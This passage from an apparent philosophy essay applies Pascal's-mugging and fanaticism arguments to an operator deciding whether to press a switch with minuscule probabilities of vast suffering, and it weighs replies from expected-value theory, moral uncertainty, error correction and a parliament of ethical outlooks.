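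The table is based on the assumption that 10^105 seconds is the largest possible harm. If she gives some probability to far larger harms and puts no limit on value, de Blanc's results suggest that the expected value may be undefined.

She may also be unsure which rule is correct. Some philosophers would treat this like any other uncertainty and average the rival theories, weighting each by how likely it is to be right. Beckstead and Thomas show that, if she ranks gambles by expected utility and respects any preference that all the theories share, giving even a tiny probability to a fanatical theory makes her fanatical. She could instead follow the theory she considers most likely, which avoids this result but ignores all the other theories.

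### Practical replies

Thinking about the switch takes time that could be used to do good elsewhere. In one of Wilkinson's examples, a $2,000 donation for bednets certainly prevents one death from malaria. At that rate, donating an hour's pay of $20 prevents one hundredth of a death, which is worth far more than avoiding 3 × 10^-46 seconds of agony. An operator who goes by expected value should therefore not spend an hour worrying about the 500-bit case. This argument fails in the 300-bit case, where an hour of thought is well worth spending to avoid an expected 16 million years of agony.

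An operator who calculates a share of 2^-500 should also ask how likely she is to have made a mistake. Suppose she sees a one-in-a-million chance that her reasoning is badly flawed, and would put the share at one in a thousand if it were. Her overall probability of agony is then at least one in a billion. This is above her threshold of one in ten billion, so she can't ignore the risk, even though the share she calculated is far below the threshold.

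Errors can also exaggerate a harm. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) continues Bostrom's story about Pascal and the mugger. A friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes about his own expected utilities, and they discuss how far this will help him avoid future muggings. The operator could reason that calculations like hers are often wrong by many powers of ten, and that hardly any ordinary act causes millions of years of agony. The figure of 16 million years is then more likely to be wrong than right, and she should reduce it. The size of the reduction depends on whether she thinks enormous errors are more likely than enormous harms, which she can't learn from the calculation itself.

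Vinding suggests limiting the influence of expected-value reasoning in general. One way is to imagine a parliament of ethical outlooks and give expected value perhaps 40 percent of the seats. The operator could then take the 16 million years into account without letting that figure decide everything. The 40 percent is arbitrary, and the operator would also need to work out what the other outlooks imply about the switch.

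Pressing the switch also has more ordinary effects. Suppose the operator drives to the laboratory and has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing an accident that leaves someone in pain for a million seconds (both numbers are invented). The expected pain from the drive is a thousandth of a second, about 3 × 10^42 times the expected agony in the 500-bit case. Vinding similarly points out that caution can increase suffering if it makes people less effective at preventing suffering. In the 300-bit case, only comparably large effects could outweigh the direct risk. For example, if running the computer in a sealed room persuaded somebody else not to connect a similar machine to the internet, pressing the switch could reduce expected suffering.
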